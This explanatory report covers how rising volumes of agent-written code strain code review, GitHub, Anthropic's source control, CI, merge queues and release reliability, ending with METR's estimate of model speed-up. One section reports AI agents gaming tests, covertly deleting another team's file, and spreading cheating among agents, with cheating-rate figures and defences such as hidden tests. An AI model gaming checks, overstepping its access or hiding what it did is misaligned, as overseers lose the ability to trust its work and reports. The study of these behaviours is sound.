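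Authors may not understand the code either. In the survey, 49% of respondents said they more often encounter authors who can't explain or justify a change, while 26% said less often. Reviewers used to skim a trusted colleague's work and read a newcomer's closely, but skimming is riskier when they can't tell how much of the change the colleague has read. Some reviewers have also ended up coaching an agent, with a colleague only passing messages between them.

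The effect on knowledge is less clear. Developers said review now feels less like mentoring, by 62% to 19%. But they were split on whether it had become less useful for understanding the codebase, with 43% saying yes and 38% no. One interviewee who had built a review agent was reluctant to let it run unattended, because reading changes was their main way of knowing what was happening in the product.

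Anthropic quotes an employee with the same worry. When everything breaks and the cause is unclear, this person writes, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Even if a lab adds enough automated reviewers to check every change carefully, the model would be reading the code instead of the engineers, who could still lose track of their own work.

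## What happens to automated testing and source control?

Computers have to store, build and test every code change, even one that no person reads. This was a small burden when people typed the code. Agents now write much of it, and Anthropic describes the systems that handle these changes as the main thing holding up its development. Public services that do the same work have struggled too.

### The load on GitHub

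GitHub hosts most open-source projects and many companies' code, so its commit counts give a rough idea of how much agents produce. In early April 2026, its chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, wrote that GitHub had 1 billion commits in 2025 and was now getting 275 million a week, on pace for 14 billion over the year (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic repeated the figures in June but dated them to mid-2026, when the real number was probably higher. GitHub counted 7.4 billion commits in September alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*.

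The fourteenfold rise may not be real, though. Tom's Hardware puts the growth over the year to September at sixfold, while Hüber, in *GitHub*, puts it at fivefold. Either rate would mean that GitHub had more than 1.2 billion commits in September 2025 alone, which contradicts the total of 1 billion for all of 2025. The 1 billion figure may count something other than commits. *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* (Williams, 2025) gives a nearly identical total for pushes, which are uploads that can each contain many commits. GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2025), gives 1.12 billion "contributions".

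Other measures rose less. Tom's Hardware reports that merged pull requests quadrupled over the year to September. GitHub's CI service ran for 1 billion minutes a week in 2025 and had already reached 2.1 billion in the April week when Daigle wrote, enough to keep more than 200,000 machines running nonstop. A four- to sixfold rise in a year is therefore a safer estimate than fourteenfold.

EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's* (2026) reports that agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. Their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to over 40%. These figures imply that agents accounted for more than half of the growth in pull requests over those six months.

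In October 2025, GitHub started work on a tenfold increase in capacity, but by February it had decided that it needed a thirtyfold increase (GitHub, 2026). Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that in April a third-party tracker found that all of GitHub's services had been up together only about 86% of the time over the previous 90 days, which means some part of the site was down for more than three hours on an average day. On 17 August, an outage of over seven hours stopped pushes, automated tests and merges, according to 新智元's *一个月73.8亿次提交！GitHub被AI代码挤爆，增配400万核还不够* (2026).

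Agents don't explain every outage. GitHub suspects that a botnet attack caused one in April, and the company was also moving its systems to new data centres. Gergely obtained figures showing that load had grown about 3.5 times in two years, and points out that other hosting companies with record growth had stayed online. By October, GitHub had added 4 million processor cores that year. *Inside GitHub's new Git storage architecture* (Raman and Celenza, 2026) describes how the company has also redesigned its storage so that thousands of agents can push to one repository at once.

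### The load at Anthropic

Anthropic merged about 2,500 changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September (Anthropic, 2026). It says source control, builds and CI have replaced coding as its bottleneck.

The comparison probably overstates the growth, because it sets a monthly average against what looks like a peak. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes the company's chart. Weekday merges were around 1,000 in January, 3,000 in late May and 17,000 in early September, with a high of 30,401 on 9 September. The early-September level is about seven times May's average, and the peak is twelve times. Over the summer, Anthropic also replaced pull requests with "change requests" in a new in-house review tool, which would inflate the count if people and agents now submit smaller changes.

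Still, even a sevenfold rise in four months is enough to break systems that had coped for years.

### Tests that fail at random

A flaky test sometimes fails when nothing is wrong, perhaps because a server answered slowly or two tests wrote to the same file. One such failure in 10,000 runs sounds harmless. But suppose a company has 10,000 tests, each with that failure rate, and CI blocks any change that fails a test. The chance that a sound change passes is:

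(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

About 63% of clean runs therefore fail. With 20,000 tests, 86% would fail, so agents that write many new tests can make a company's CI less reliable. A lab that ran the original suite once for each of 30,000 changes a day would get about 19,000 false failures daily. An agent that treats one of these as a real failure may spend an hour trying to fix working code.

The usual remedy for flaky tests is to rerun any test that fails. A flaky test then has to fail twice in a row to fail the run, which happens in only about one clean run in 10,000. But a retry also lets through real faults that appear only some of the time. If a change makes a test fail half the time, a single run misses the fault in 50% of cases, and a run with one retry misses it in 75%.

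The machines that run the tests can fail at random too. *Reliable builds are the actual unlock* (2026), an account by an engineer at the software-testing company mabl, reports that output rose about fourfold from one quarter to the next. Builds failed because a download broke off or a machine lacked a program it needed. When four separate faults coincided, the merge queue stopped and the company lost a day at a time.

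### How many changes can a merge queue handle?

If a full test run takes 30 minutes, a queue that tests one change at a time can merge at most 48 changes a day, however fast agents write code. Testing changes in batches of 20 raises the limit to 960. But one bad change fails the whole batch, so larger batches fail more often.

| Changes in batch | Batch passes if each change is 98% sound | Batch passes if each is 99.5% sound |
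|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99.5% |
| 5 | 90% | 98% |
| 20 | 67% | 90% |
| 50 | 36% | 78% |
| 100 | 13% | 61% |

When a batch of 20 fails, the queue can find the faulty change by testing the first ten, then half of whichever group contains the fault, and so on, which takes four or five more runs. With a third of batches failing, the average batch needs about 2.5 runs, and the limit falls from 960 changes a day to fewer than 400. Without retries, flaky tests in the suite of 10,000 would cut the share of batches that pass from 67% to 25%, and many of the searches would be for a faulty change that doesn't exist.

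Bigger batches can't solve the problem at Anthropic's volume. At 30,000 changes a day, each half-hour test run would have to cover 625 changes. If each change had a 98% chance of passing, the whole batch would pass about three times in a million. Even at 99.9%, it would pass 54% of the time.

Speculative testing shortens the wait by using more computing power. Say changes A, B and C are in the queue. The system tests A alone, A with B, and A with B and C, all at the same time. If every run passes, it merges all three changes in half an hour. If A fails, the other two results are useless because both runs included A.

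This works well near the front of the queue and worse further back. If each change has a 98% chance of passing, the run for the 20th change is useful only if the 19 ahead of it pass, which happens 68% of the time. For the 50th change, it's 37%. A system could prepare for every outcome, with one run of B that includes A and one that doesn't, four runs for C, and so on. It would never have to wait for earlier results, but ten changes would need 1,023 runs.

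In 2019, Uber described a compromise in which its queue used past data to estimate how likely each change was to pass and to conflict with others, then tested only the combinations it was most likely to need. The queue also identified changes that couldn't affect each other and let them merge separately. Estimates trained on people's changes might be less reliable for agents' changes, because agents' mistakes may follow different patterns.

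Google shortens the wait for tests by running only some of them before a merge. It runs others afterwards on batches of changes, then finds and reverts any change that caused a failure. The main branch can therefore stay broken for a while, and anyone who starts work from it inherits the fault. This might disrupt a few human developers for a morning, but if hundreds of agents are starting tasks every minute, many could try to repair the same fault at once.

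Google has also had machines submitting code for years. People made most of the commits to its central repository until 2012, after which automated commits began to climb. *Monorepo tooling*, a compilation of figures from other sources, puts the repository's volume at more than 50,000 changes a day. Anthropic's peak therefore isn't unprecedented, though Google has far more engineers and had many years to prepare.

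### Running fewer tests

Most changes can't affect most tests, so test selection uses a map of which files depend on which others to run only the tests that a change could affect. A fix to the date function from the export-button example would trigger tests for exports and invoices, but not for logins. *Monorepo tooling* reports that the payments company Stripe runs about 5% of its tests for each change and merges around 1,145 changes a day.

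Running only selected tests also reduces false failures. If each test is as flaky as before, running 500 tests instead of 10,000 would cut the share of clean runs blocked by random failures from 63% to about 5%.

The savings are small when someone edits a file that the whole company uses, because CI still runs nearly every test. If a test reads a settings file that the map doesn't list, CI will skip that test when someone changes the settings. Uber's newer tool, Tango, lets each team choose how far to follow the map, according to EngFlow's *Four war stories and a demo* (2026). For example, one workflow might test only code one step away from the change. If someone changed the date function, this workflow would test the export page that uses it but skip the monthly report that uses the export page.

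Caching lets a build system skip steps whose inputs haven't changed. For each step, such as compiling one file, the system computes a fingerprint of all the inputs and saves the output under it, so later builds with the same inputs can reuse that output. This suits agents well, since fifty agents that start from the same version of the code can share one build. But a cached result can be wrong if the step also depends on something the fingerprint doesn't cover, like today's date or a file on the internet.

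Even with these savings, the volume is rising quickly. RedMonk's *Dealing with the Next Bottleneck* reports that customers of EngFlow, which sells faster builds, went from running 250 million build steps a week to nearly 2 billion within a year. New customers may account for part of that rise. General Motors uses its own system for CI, model training and agents that run full builds before submitting pull requests to people. One of its engineers called it "kind of scary" that some changes now merge automatically.

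### Many agents in one codebase

Two agents that edit the same folder at once will overwrite each other's work or test half-finished code, so each needs its own working copy. Git worktrees, available since 2015, give each task a separate folder while sharing one stored history. According to GitHub's *Getting more from each token*, worktrees became popular only recently.

Separate folders delay conflicts until the changes merge. A textual conflict occurs when two changes affect the same lines. Git detects the conflict and stops the merge, and a person or an agent chooses between the versions. This takes time but rarely causes damage.

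Semantic conflicts, like the renamed date function that crashed the code after merging, are more dangerous because Git doesn't detect them. Some don't cause a crash. Suppose a function returns how long a job should wait, in seconds. One agent changes it to milliseconds and updates every place that uses it, while another agent adds a new job that treats the value as seconds. Each change passes its tests alone, but together they make the new job wait 1,000 times too long. Only a test that checks the wait and runs on the combined code can catch this.

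The number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of changes. A set of n pending changes contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 changes make 45 pairs and 80 make 3,160. If one pair in 1,000 conflicts, and conflicts are independent, the chance of at least one conflict rises from 4% to 96%. The chance that any given change conflicts with another rises from 0.9% to 7.6%, because there are 79 other changes instead of nine.

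The risk of conflicts depends on how many changes are open at once, which by Little's law is the rate at which changes are opened multiplied by the average time each stays open. A team that writes eight times as many changes but merges each in an eighth of the time has the same number open as before. Slow testing delays every change and gives it more time to conflict with others. Dividing the code into parts that rarely affect each other also helps, because most pairs of changes then cannot conflict.

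Rickard's *Pushing 4.7M Commits an Hour* describes agents working in parallel at large scale. Anthropic had 2,000 Claude Code sessions coordinate through Git to write a C compiler, and a project to rewrite the programming tool Bun in another language averaged 695 commits an hour for two weeks. Rickard, who is building a Git server, also reached 4.79 million pushes an hour in a benchmark that spread them over 1,408 branches. The benchmark therefore measures how fast a server can store work in progress, and gives little evidence of how fast anyone could combine it.

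Ordinary Git also slows down combining changes because it accepts a push to a branch only if the new work builds on the branch's latest version. If someone else has pushed in the meantime, the sender has to download the new version, reapply their change on top of it and try again. At 30,000 merges a day, the main branch changes every 2.9 seconds on average. If an attempt takes ten seconds and merges arrive at random, only about 3% of attempts would succeed.

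typesanitizer, in *An outsider's perspective on Scion and Mononoke*, describes how Facebook solved this years ago by letting the server put each change on top of the latest version itself. This ends the race between senders. It does nothing about semantic conflicts, which still need tests.

### Anthropic's replacement for Git

Anthropic keeps all its code in one repository, known as a monorepo. The history of its main branch alone takes up nearly 100 GB, and a compressed working copy takes up more than 25 GB. GitHub's enterprise service has a hard limit of 100 GB per repository, which Dropbox was also approaching, according to its *Reducing our monorepo size to improve developer velocity*.

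CI at Anthropic checks out the code about 25 million times a day. Even at 30,000 merges a day, that is more than 800 checkouts per merge, partly because one change sets off many test jobs and CI also tests work that never merges. If every checkout copied 25 GB, the traffic would come to 625 petabytes a day, or 58 terabits a second, which is more than the 50 terabits a second of network capacity GitHub added across its platform in 2026.

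Companies avoid copying the whole repository every time, but the usual shortcuts have limits. At the peak, Anthropic ran several hundred mirrors, extra copies of the repository that shared the load, and they became harder to operate as merges increased. Datadog, which monitors other companies' software, had a similar problem when hundreds of CI jobs fetched code at once from the same few servers. Each fetch could take several seconds of processor time. Adding servers helped little and sometimes made the problem worse.

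Git has trouble here because every copy of a repository is complete. This suits most projects, since developers can work offline and need no central server. In *Git at any scale*, written for the coding-tool company Cursor, Martí explains that the design made sense for the Linux kernel, with its many scattered maintainers, but calls hosting Git at scale "a nightmare". Anthropic's agents are always online, so its engineers built a centralised system called Scion instead. Anthropic says Scion needs one two-hundredth of the processing power and memory of the old mirrors, and that a checkout takes seconds instead of minutes.

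In five months, seven people built Scion and the new review tool and moved the company onto them. Steve Newman (2026), in *Anthropic's Scion*, compares this to a similar project at Google that took a larger team more than four years, though Google's was harder in some ways. Agents created most of the load that overwhelmed Git, but they also helped a small team replace it quickly, which is fairly good evidence against treating bottlenecks as fixed.

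The project is weaker evidence on whether agents can design something new. Scion takes important ideas from Mononoke, Meta's open-source server for the same purpose, and Anthropic added more credit to its post after critics complained. Scion also seems to rely on Google's commercial database and file services for its hardest storage problems. Human engineers had to stop Claude from over-engineering parts of the system to handle hypothetical problems.

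Rojas (2026), in *An AI lab's code merges jumped from 2,500 a day last spring*, reports that after Anthropic removed one bottleneck, the pressure moved to builds and testing. The company describes demand for merging code as "practically infinite" and says each bottleneck it removes leads to more code. If so, testing may stay near its limit however much capacity Anthropic adds.

### Tracing, limiting and undoing changes

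Git saves only a few details with each commit, which was enough when the author could explain the change. In *Agent native version control*, nmbr7 proposes also saving what engineers call provenance for an agent's change: the model and its settings, the prompt, the reasoning, the checks the agent ran and any other agents' changes that the change depended on.

Suppose a lab discovers that one version of its model tends to hide errors by replacing missing data with zeros. If each commit names the model version, the lab can search for every change it needs to inspect. Without that record, it would have to look through hundreds of thousands of changes. Recording who gave the instruction matters too, because that person has to say whether the change did what they wanted.

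The co-author label that many agents add to their commits has no room for the prompt or the checks, and it is sometimes false. Gergely mentions that Microsoft's VS Code editor credited its Copilot assistant as co-author of commits that Copilot had nothing to do with. A record is more trustworthy if the system that runs the agent writes it and the agent can't edit it.

Zed's *Software Is Made Between Commits* proposes going further by storing the whole conversation with an agent alongside the code. This would help a colleague who wants to know why a line exists, although the agent's explanation may not be the real reason for what it did. Storing the conversation could also preserve passwords or customer data that someone pasted into a prompt.

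Permissions limit the damage when an agent makes a mistake or someone hijacks it. An agent that fixes a button needs to write to its own branch, but it doesn't need to merge to main, change the CI rules or read the company's passwords. An agent that could weaken the tests might do so to get its change through. At Databricks, typesanitizer has built safeguards to stop agents from accidentally putting Git repositories into states that make every command extremely slow.

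If other checks miss a bad change, engineers can still revert it. Git does this by adding a new commit that reverses the original, which works well if no later changes depend on the original. At May's rate, Anthropic would merge about 100 changes in the hour after a bad one. At 30,000 a day, it would merge 1,250 in that hour, and any of them might depend on the bad change.

On 23 April 2026, a fault in GitHub's merge queue silently undid earlier work. The fault affected groups of two or more pull requests that used a common way of combining commits. GitHub counted 2,092 affected pull requests in 658 repositories. Nobody lost data, because Git still held every commit, but GitHub couldn't safely repair all the main branches automatically. Engineers at the affected companies had to undo the faulty merges and reapply the missing commits by hand.

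### Does testing compete with research?

Most tests of ordinary software run on general-purpose processors, whereas labs train models on specialised AI chips. A lab can therefore buy more CI capacity without taking chips away from experiments, though both draw on the same money and electricity. CI and research also share some systems. Anthropic's CI used a large part of its capacity to fetch code until Scion made checkouts faster. This freed 25% of CI's processor capacity and also helped research jobs.

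Code that trains models needs some testing on AI chips, because some faults appear only there. Suppose each change needs a ten-minute training run on eight chips. At 30,000 changes a day, these tests would occupy 1,667 chips around the clock. If only 5% of changes touch training code, running the test only for those changes cuts that to 83 chips, a small number for a leading lab. The lab could use even fewer chips by testing all 1,500 changes together each night. If a single bad change crashed the run, a binary search would find it in about 11 more runs.

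This works for faults that crash the run. Catching a change that makes the model slightly worse takes much more compute. If scores vary randomly between runs with a standard deviation of one point, and the change lowers them by half a point, the lab needs 32 runs with the change and 32 without to make the difference twice its standard error. Those 64 runs would use the lab's experiment compute. A lab could do that for a few important changes, but doing it for 1,500 changes a day would take 96,000 training runs a day.

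## Do more regressions reach users?

Suppose 2% of a company's changes cause a failure in the live system. At 100 changes a day, the company would have two failures a day. If agents raise the number of changes to 800 a day and the failure rate stays the same, it would have 16. To keep failures at two a day, the company would have to cut the failure rate to 0.25%, an eighth of the original rate.

Days without a failure would also almost disappear. With 100 changes a day, the chance of having no failures is 0.98^100, or 13%, about one day a week. With 800, it is about one in ten million.

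Smaller changes could offset some of this, because each one should be less likely to fail. If engineers were only splitting the same work into eight pieces, total failures might not rise. But Anthropic's eightfold rise is in lines of code, which splitting doesn't affect.

### How good is model-written code?

Anthropic says good code must work and be clear enough for another engineer to understand and build on. As evidence that Claude's code works, the company cites a 76% success rate on open-ended tasks and says staff have needed to correct Claude or take over from it less and less often for a year. But a Claude model judges success from the session alone, and regressions often appear later. If a fix to an export button broke invoices at the end of the month, the session could still count as a success.

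Anthropic's staff don't fully agree on the second requirement. Many think Claude's code was worse than people's in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, and the company expects it to be better within the year. But even if people and agents each introduce one fault per 1,000 lines, eight times as many lines will contain eight times as many faults. Anthropic doesn't report failures per merged change, which would show whether better checks have offset the extra faults.

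Code can pass a project's tests and still not satisfy its maintainers. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing who had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives a model a real bug report and grades the fix with automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed those tests.

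METR adjusted that figure for strict or inconsistent reviewers. The maintainers also judged 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore scores each model relative to 68%, so if the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, the model would score 50%.

Some rejections were about style, but others were for fixes that didn't work or that broke other code, a regression the tests had missed. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR suspects that better prompting could solve many of the problems.

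Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives newer models a stricter test. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, recruited more than 20 open-source developers to build tasks from projects they maintain. The developers spent over 40 hours on each task and wrote criteria for whether they would merge a change. A solution that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero, and other solutions get a weighted score. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a new high of 49.1% for Fable 5.2.

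The share of Fable's changes that maintainers would merge may differ from 49.1%. A solution can clear every blocking criterion and still lose points, so the share that clears them all is probably higher. The tasks are also harder and vaguer than much everyday work.

FrontierCode tests for a kind of fault that easily reaches users. In some tasks, the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code, and the same bug exists in a similar part that the prompt doesn't mention. An agent that fixes only the reported bug will still pass a test for it. Human code has such gaps too. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the one the project originally merged, and Cognition's audits often found edge cases in the originals.

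The best evidence on the effect of volume comes from projects that adopted the Cursor editor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 of them with 1,380 similar projects that didn't adopt it. Adopters added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from static analysis, in which a program scans code for suspicious patterns without running it, rose by 30% and stayed high. Code complexity rose by 42%.

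Most of the extra warnings came with the extra code. After He and colleagues accounted for changes in each project's size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by only 9%. This is roughly what we would expect from more code of similar quality. Complexity also seems to slow later work, but by their estimate it would have to rise about threefold to cancel the speed gained from Cursor, so the gain probably faded partly because some developers stopped using the editor. The study's models are now old, and a warning doesn't necessarily mean that the software failed.

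DORA's surveys come closer to measuring failures in production, and they linked AI use to less stable releases in both 2024 and 2025. Google Cloud attributes the link to the volume of changes, arguing that more changes lead to more instability when teams lack strong automated testing, mature version control and fast feedback. DORA's Nathen Harvey told TechTarget that throughput tends to improve first because of the constant pressure to move faster.

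At a 2% failure rate, going from 100 changes to 800 would raise the number of failures from two to 16. If the 7.2% rise in instability that DORA estimated in 2024 meant a failure rate of 2.14%, there would be about 17 failures. Nearly all of the increase would come from the number of changes.

### How three faults reached Claude Code users

In early 2026, users began to complain that Claude Code had become worse. By mid-April the business press was covering the complaints, as in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026). Nine days after that article, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes.

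The first was a deliberate trade-off. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users said they preferred the better results, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

The second was a bug in code shipped on 26 March. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. To reduce the cost of resuming old sessions, engineers decided to clear this reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour, but the code cleared it again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of its decisions, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug also kept repeated requests from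 using the cache that makes them cheaper, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits early.

This change had passed several human and automated reviews, as well as unit tests of small pieces of code and end-to-end tests of the whole product. Anthropic's staff had also been using the product themselves. But the bug appeared only in sessions that had gone idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it from the engineers who tried to reproduce it. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

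Anthropic then ran its automated reviewer on the faulty pull requests. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could read the other relevant repositories, while Opus 4.6 missed it. The company is now giving its reviewer access to more repositories. But this was a small test on one known bug. Looking at past incidents more broadly, Anthropic estimated that automated review would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind them.

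The third fault was a two-sentence instruction. Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, so Anthropic told it to keep text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Anthropic found no regression in weeks of internal testing and released the instruction with the new model on 16 April. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed one line of the instructions at a time and measured the effect with a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

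The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked at first like normal variation in feedback. Anthropic says users' reports allowed it to find the problems. The case is evidence that a lab with heavy automated checking can miss a serious fault for two weeks. Anthropic doesn't say whether a person or Claude wrote the caching bug, so the case doesn't show that agents introduce more faults.

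Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the same version of Claude Code as the public, and that every change to the tool's instructions would go through a broad set of evaluations for each model. Changes that might make the model less capable will also get a soak period, in which they run for a while before a wider release.

### When agents write code to pass the tests

A passing test is weaker evidence that a feature works if the author was trying to pass the test rather than make the feature work. Suppose the test for the export button uses the date 3 May. An agent can pass it by writing code that handles only that date correctly. It could also delete the test or change its expected answer. Researchers call this reward hacking, because training rewards models for passing automated checks.

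For example, suppose 80 of 100 changes are sound and 20 are faulty, and all the sound ones pass the tests along with two faulty ones. Of the 82 that pass, 2.4% are faulty. If agents game the tests so that ten faulty changes pass, that share rises to 11%, even though the agents are no worse at writing code.

Retrying has a similar effect even when the agent does not game the tests. If each faulty attempt has a 10% chance of passing, an agent that makes up to ten such attempts will get faulty code past the tests 65% of the time.

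How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash most, at 62.8%. Gray Swan reports 8.0% for the newer Gemini 4 Neon. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

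Gray Swan also counts cheating other than test gaming. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report it. Rates from such scenarios may not match those in a lab's daily work. But if even 0.8% of 800 daily changes involved cheating, that would be about six a day, three times the number of failures the company in the opening example could tolerate.

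Agents that work together may cheat more. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

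In a shared codebase, any merged change is an accepted example that other agents can read. If Vaid's results carry over, one gamed test that gets past review could lead to many more, and removing it later may not stop the cheating. In the experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem with no examples in view, compared with 32% of agents that had seen none.

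People and AI judges both miss some cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known loopholes in coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. A lab could put similar traps in its own codebase, but they would measure only the kinds of cheating that somebody had thought of.

### Preventing failures and limiting the damage

The Claude Code bug passed many checks, so teams also need safeguards that work after release. The earliest safeguard is for someone other than the code's author to write the tests from the task description alone. If an agent misreads the description and writes its own tests, they will repeat the mistake and the code will pass. A second agent can write the tests, though it may make some of the same mistakes. The code's author should not have permission to edit them.

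A useful new test should fail on the old code, which still has the bug. It should also fail when engineers deliberately add a fault to the new code, a technique called mutation testing. If they add 50 small faults and the tests catch only 30, the tests will probably miss many real faults too.

Held-out tests are hidden from the agent that writes the code. The agent can run the visible tests while it works, and CI runs the hidden ones when the agent submits its change. Code that handles only 3 May, the date in a visible test, will fail a hidden test that uses 4 June. The gap between the two pass rates is a rough measure of how much the agent games the tests. If its work passes 98% of visible tests and 85% of comparable hidden ones, the visible results overstate the work's quality.

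Hidden tests gradually lose their value because the agent learns something about what they check from each failure report. A team can slow this by reporting only an overall pass or fail, limiting attempts and replacing the tests regularly.

Staged release limits the harm from faults that get past every test, but a small stage may not have enough traffic to reveal them. Suppose one request in 1,000 normally fails and a bad change doubles that rate. In 1,000 requests, the team would expect two errors instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance. In 20,000, it would expect 40 instead of 20, which is unlikely to be chance. A stage can also be too short. The Claude Code bug appeared only after an hour of inactivity, so a half-hour stage would have missed it.

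A higher volume of changes also makes it harder to find the one that caused a regression. If each of 800 changes a day spends an hour in the first stage, about 33 are there at any moment, and any of them could have caused a jump in errors. Many teams use feature flags, which give each change its own switch, so an engineer can turn off one change and leave the others running.

With automatic rollback, the release system restores the previous version when errors cross a set limit, without waiting for a person. Faster recovery can offset more failures. If failures rise from two a day to 16 but the time to undo each one falls from 60 minutes to 7.5, faulty versions are still live for a total of two hours a day. The team has to set the limit carefully because false alarms cause needless rollbacks. Rollback also depends on what the team monitors. The caching bug crashed nothing, but it increased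 cache misses, so an alarm on those might have caught it.

An error budget combines these numbers into a limit on how freely a team can release. A service that aims to work 99.9% of the time can fail for 43 minutes in a 30-day month. The team releases as it likes until it has used up that budget, then stops shipping new features and works on reliability. A failure that affects only some users counts in proportion, so an hour's failure for 1% of users uses 0.6 minutes of the budget.

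| Failures per day | Users affected | Time to roll back | Budget used per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 60 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 16 | 1% | 60 minutes | 288 minutes |
| 16 | 1% | 5 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 16 | 10% | 5 minutes | 240 minutes |

The third row has eight times as many failures as the first, but they do less harm in total, so a company can let more regressions reach users and still run a more reliable service as long as it contains each one quickly. But if one of the month's 480 failures reached every user for 45 minutes, it would exceed the whole budget.

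### Faults that raise no errors

Staged release and rollback help only if someone notices a symptom. A data pipeline that drops 2% of documents, mostly long ones, may cause no noticeable symptoms until people use the finished model, after the lab has already paid to train it.

The easiest defence is to count what enters and leaves the pipeline, though this only catches faults that change a quantity someone thought to measure. If 50 million documents go in and 49 million come out, comparing the totals reveals the loss immediately, and a drop in average length shows that the missing documents were longer than average.

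For a reference run, the lab trains a small model with fixed data, settings and random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices) and records the results at every step. Engineers repeat the run after changing the code. Many changes, such as those that make the code faster or tidier, shouldn't affect the results. One repeat can be enough to check these, because any difference means that the change did something its author didn't intend.

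Chips that work in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, and rounding then changes the last digits. The lab can force a fixed order, which slows training, or accept small differences, which could hide a small fault.

To learn whether a change that is supposed to alter the model has made it better or worse, a lab needs an ablation, which means training with and without the change and comparing the results. Reference runs can't settle this. With the random variation assumed earlier, detecting a loss of half a point took 64 runs, so testing 30 changes separately would take 1,920 runs.

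A lab can do much better by testing the changes together. It trains 64 models, each with a different selection of the 30 changes, chosen so that every change is present in exactly half of them. The same 64 runs can measure all 30 changes if their effects simply add up, but they don't always. Anthropic found that its word limit hurt coding in combination with other changes to the instructions, and finding such combinations takes more runs.

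Small losses can also build up unnoticed. Suppose a lab compares each night's reference run with the previous night's and investigates only drops of at least one point. If a new change lowers the score by a tenth of a point every night for 20 nights, no single drop will be large enough to investigate, but the model will end up two points worse. Comparing against a fixed run from months earlier would reveal the loss, though engineers would still need ablations to find the causes.

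Faults in evaluation code are easier to catch. A saved model doesn't change, so if its score falls from 71 to 68 after someone edits the evaluation, and chance can't explain the drop, the edit caused it. The lab can also keep a set of answers that people have graded by hand and rerun the scoring code on them after every change. In a small check of this kind on SWE-bench Verified, METR had maintainers review 31 fixes that the automated tests had rejected, covering 27 problems. They found valid fixes for only one of those problems.

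Researchers are more likely to look for an error when a score falls than when it rises, because a scoring bug that adds three points may look like a successful experiment. Unless a lab checks good results as carefully as bad ones, the scoring bugs that remain will tend to make its models look better than they are.

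## Are the models themselves improving faster as a result?

Anthropic's models are probably improving faster as a result, at roughly twice the earlier rate. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its models were improving no faster than before. Both labs calculate progress speed-up by dividing the current slope of a capability index by its slope in an earlier period, so the result depends on how the index works and which earlier period the lab uses.

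### METR's measurement at Anthropic

METR had unusually good access for its assessment of Anthropic. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but didn't try the models itself.

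The public part of the evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Such an index uses a table of benchmark scores to estimate how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each model is. A model that does well on hard benchmarks gets a high score even if nobody tested it on easy ones, so models from different years can be compared on one scale.

METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

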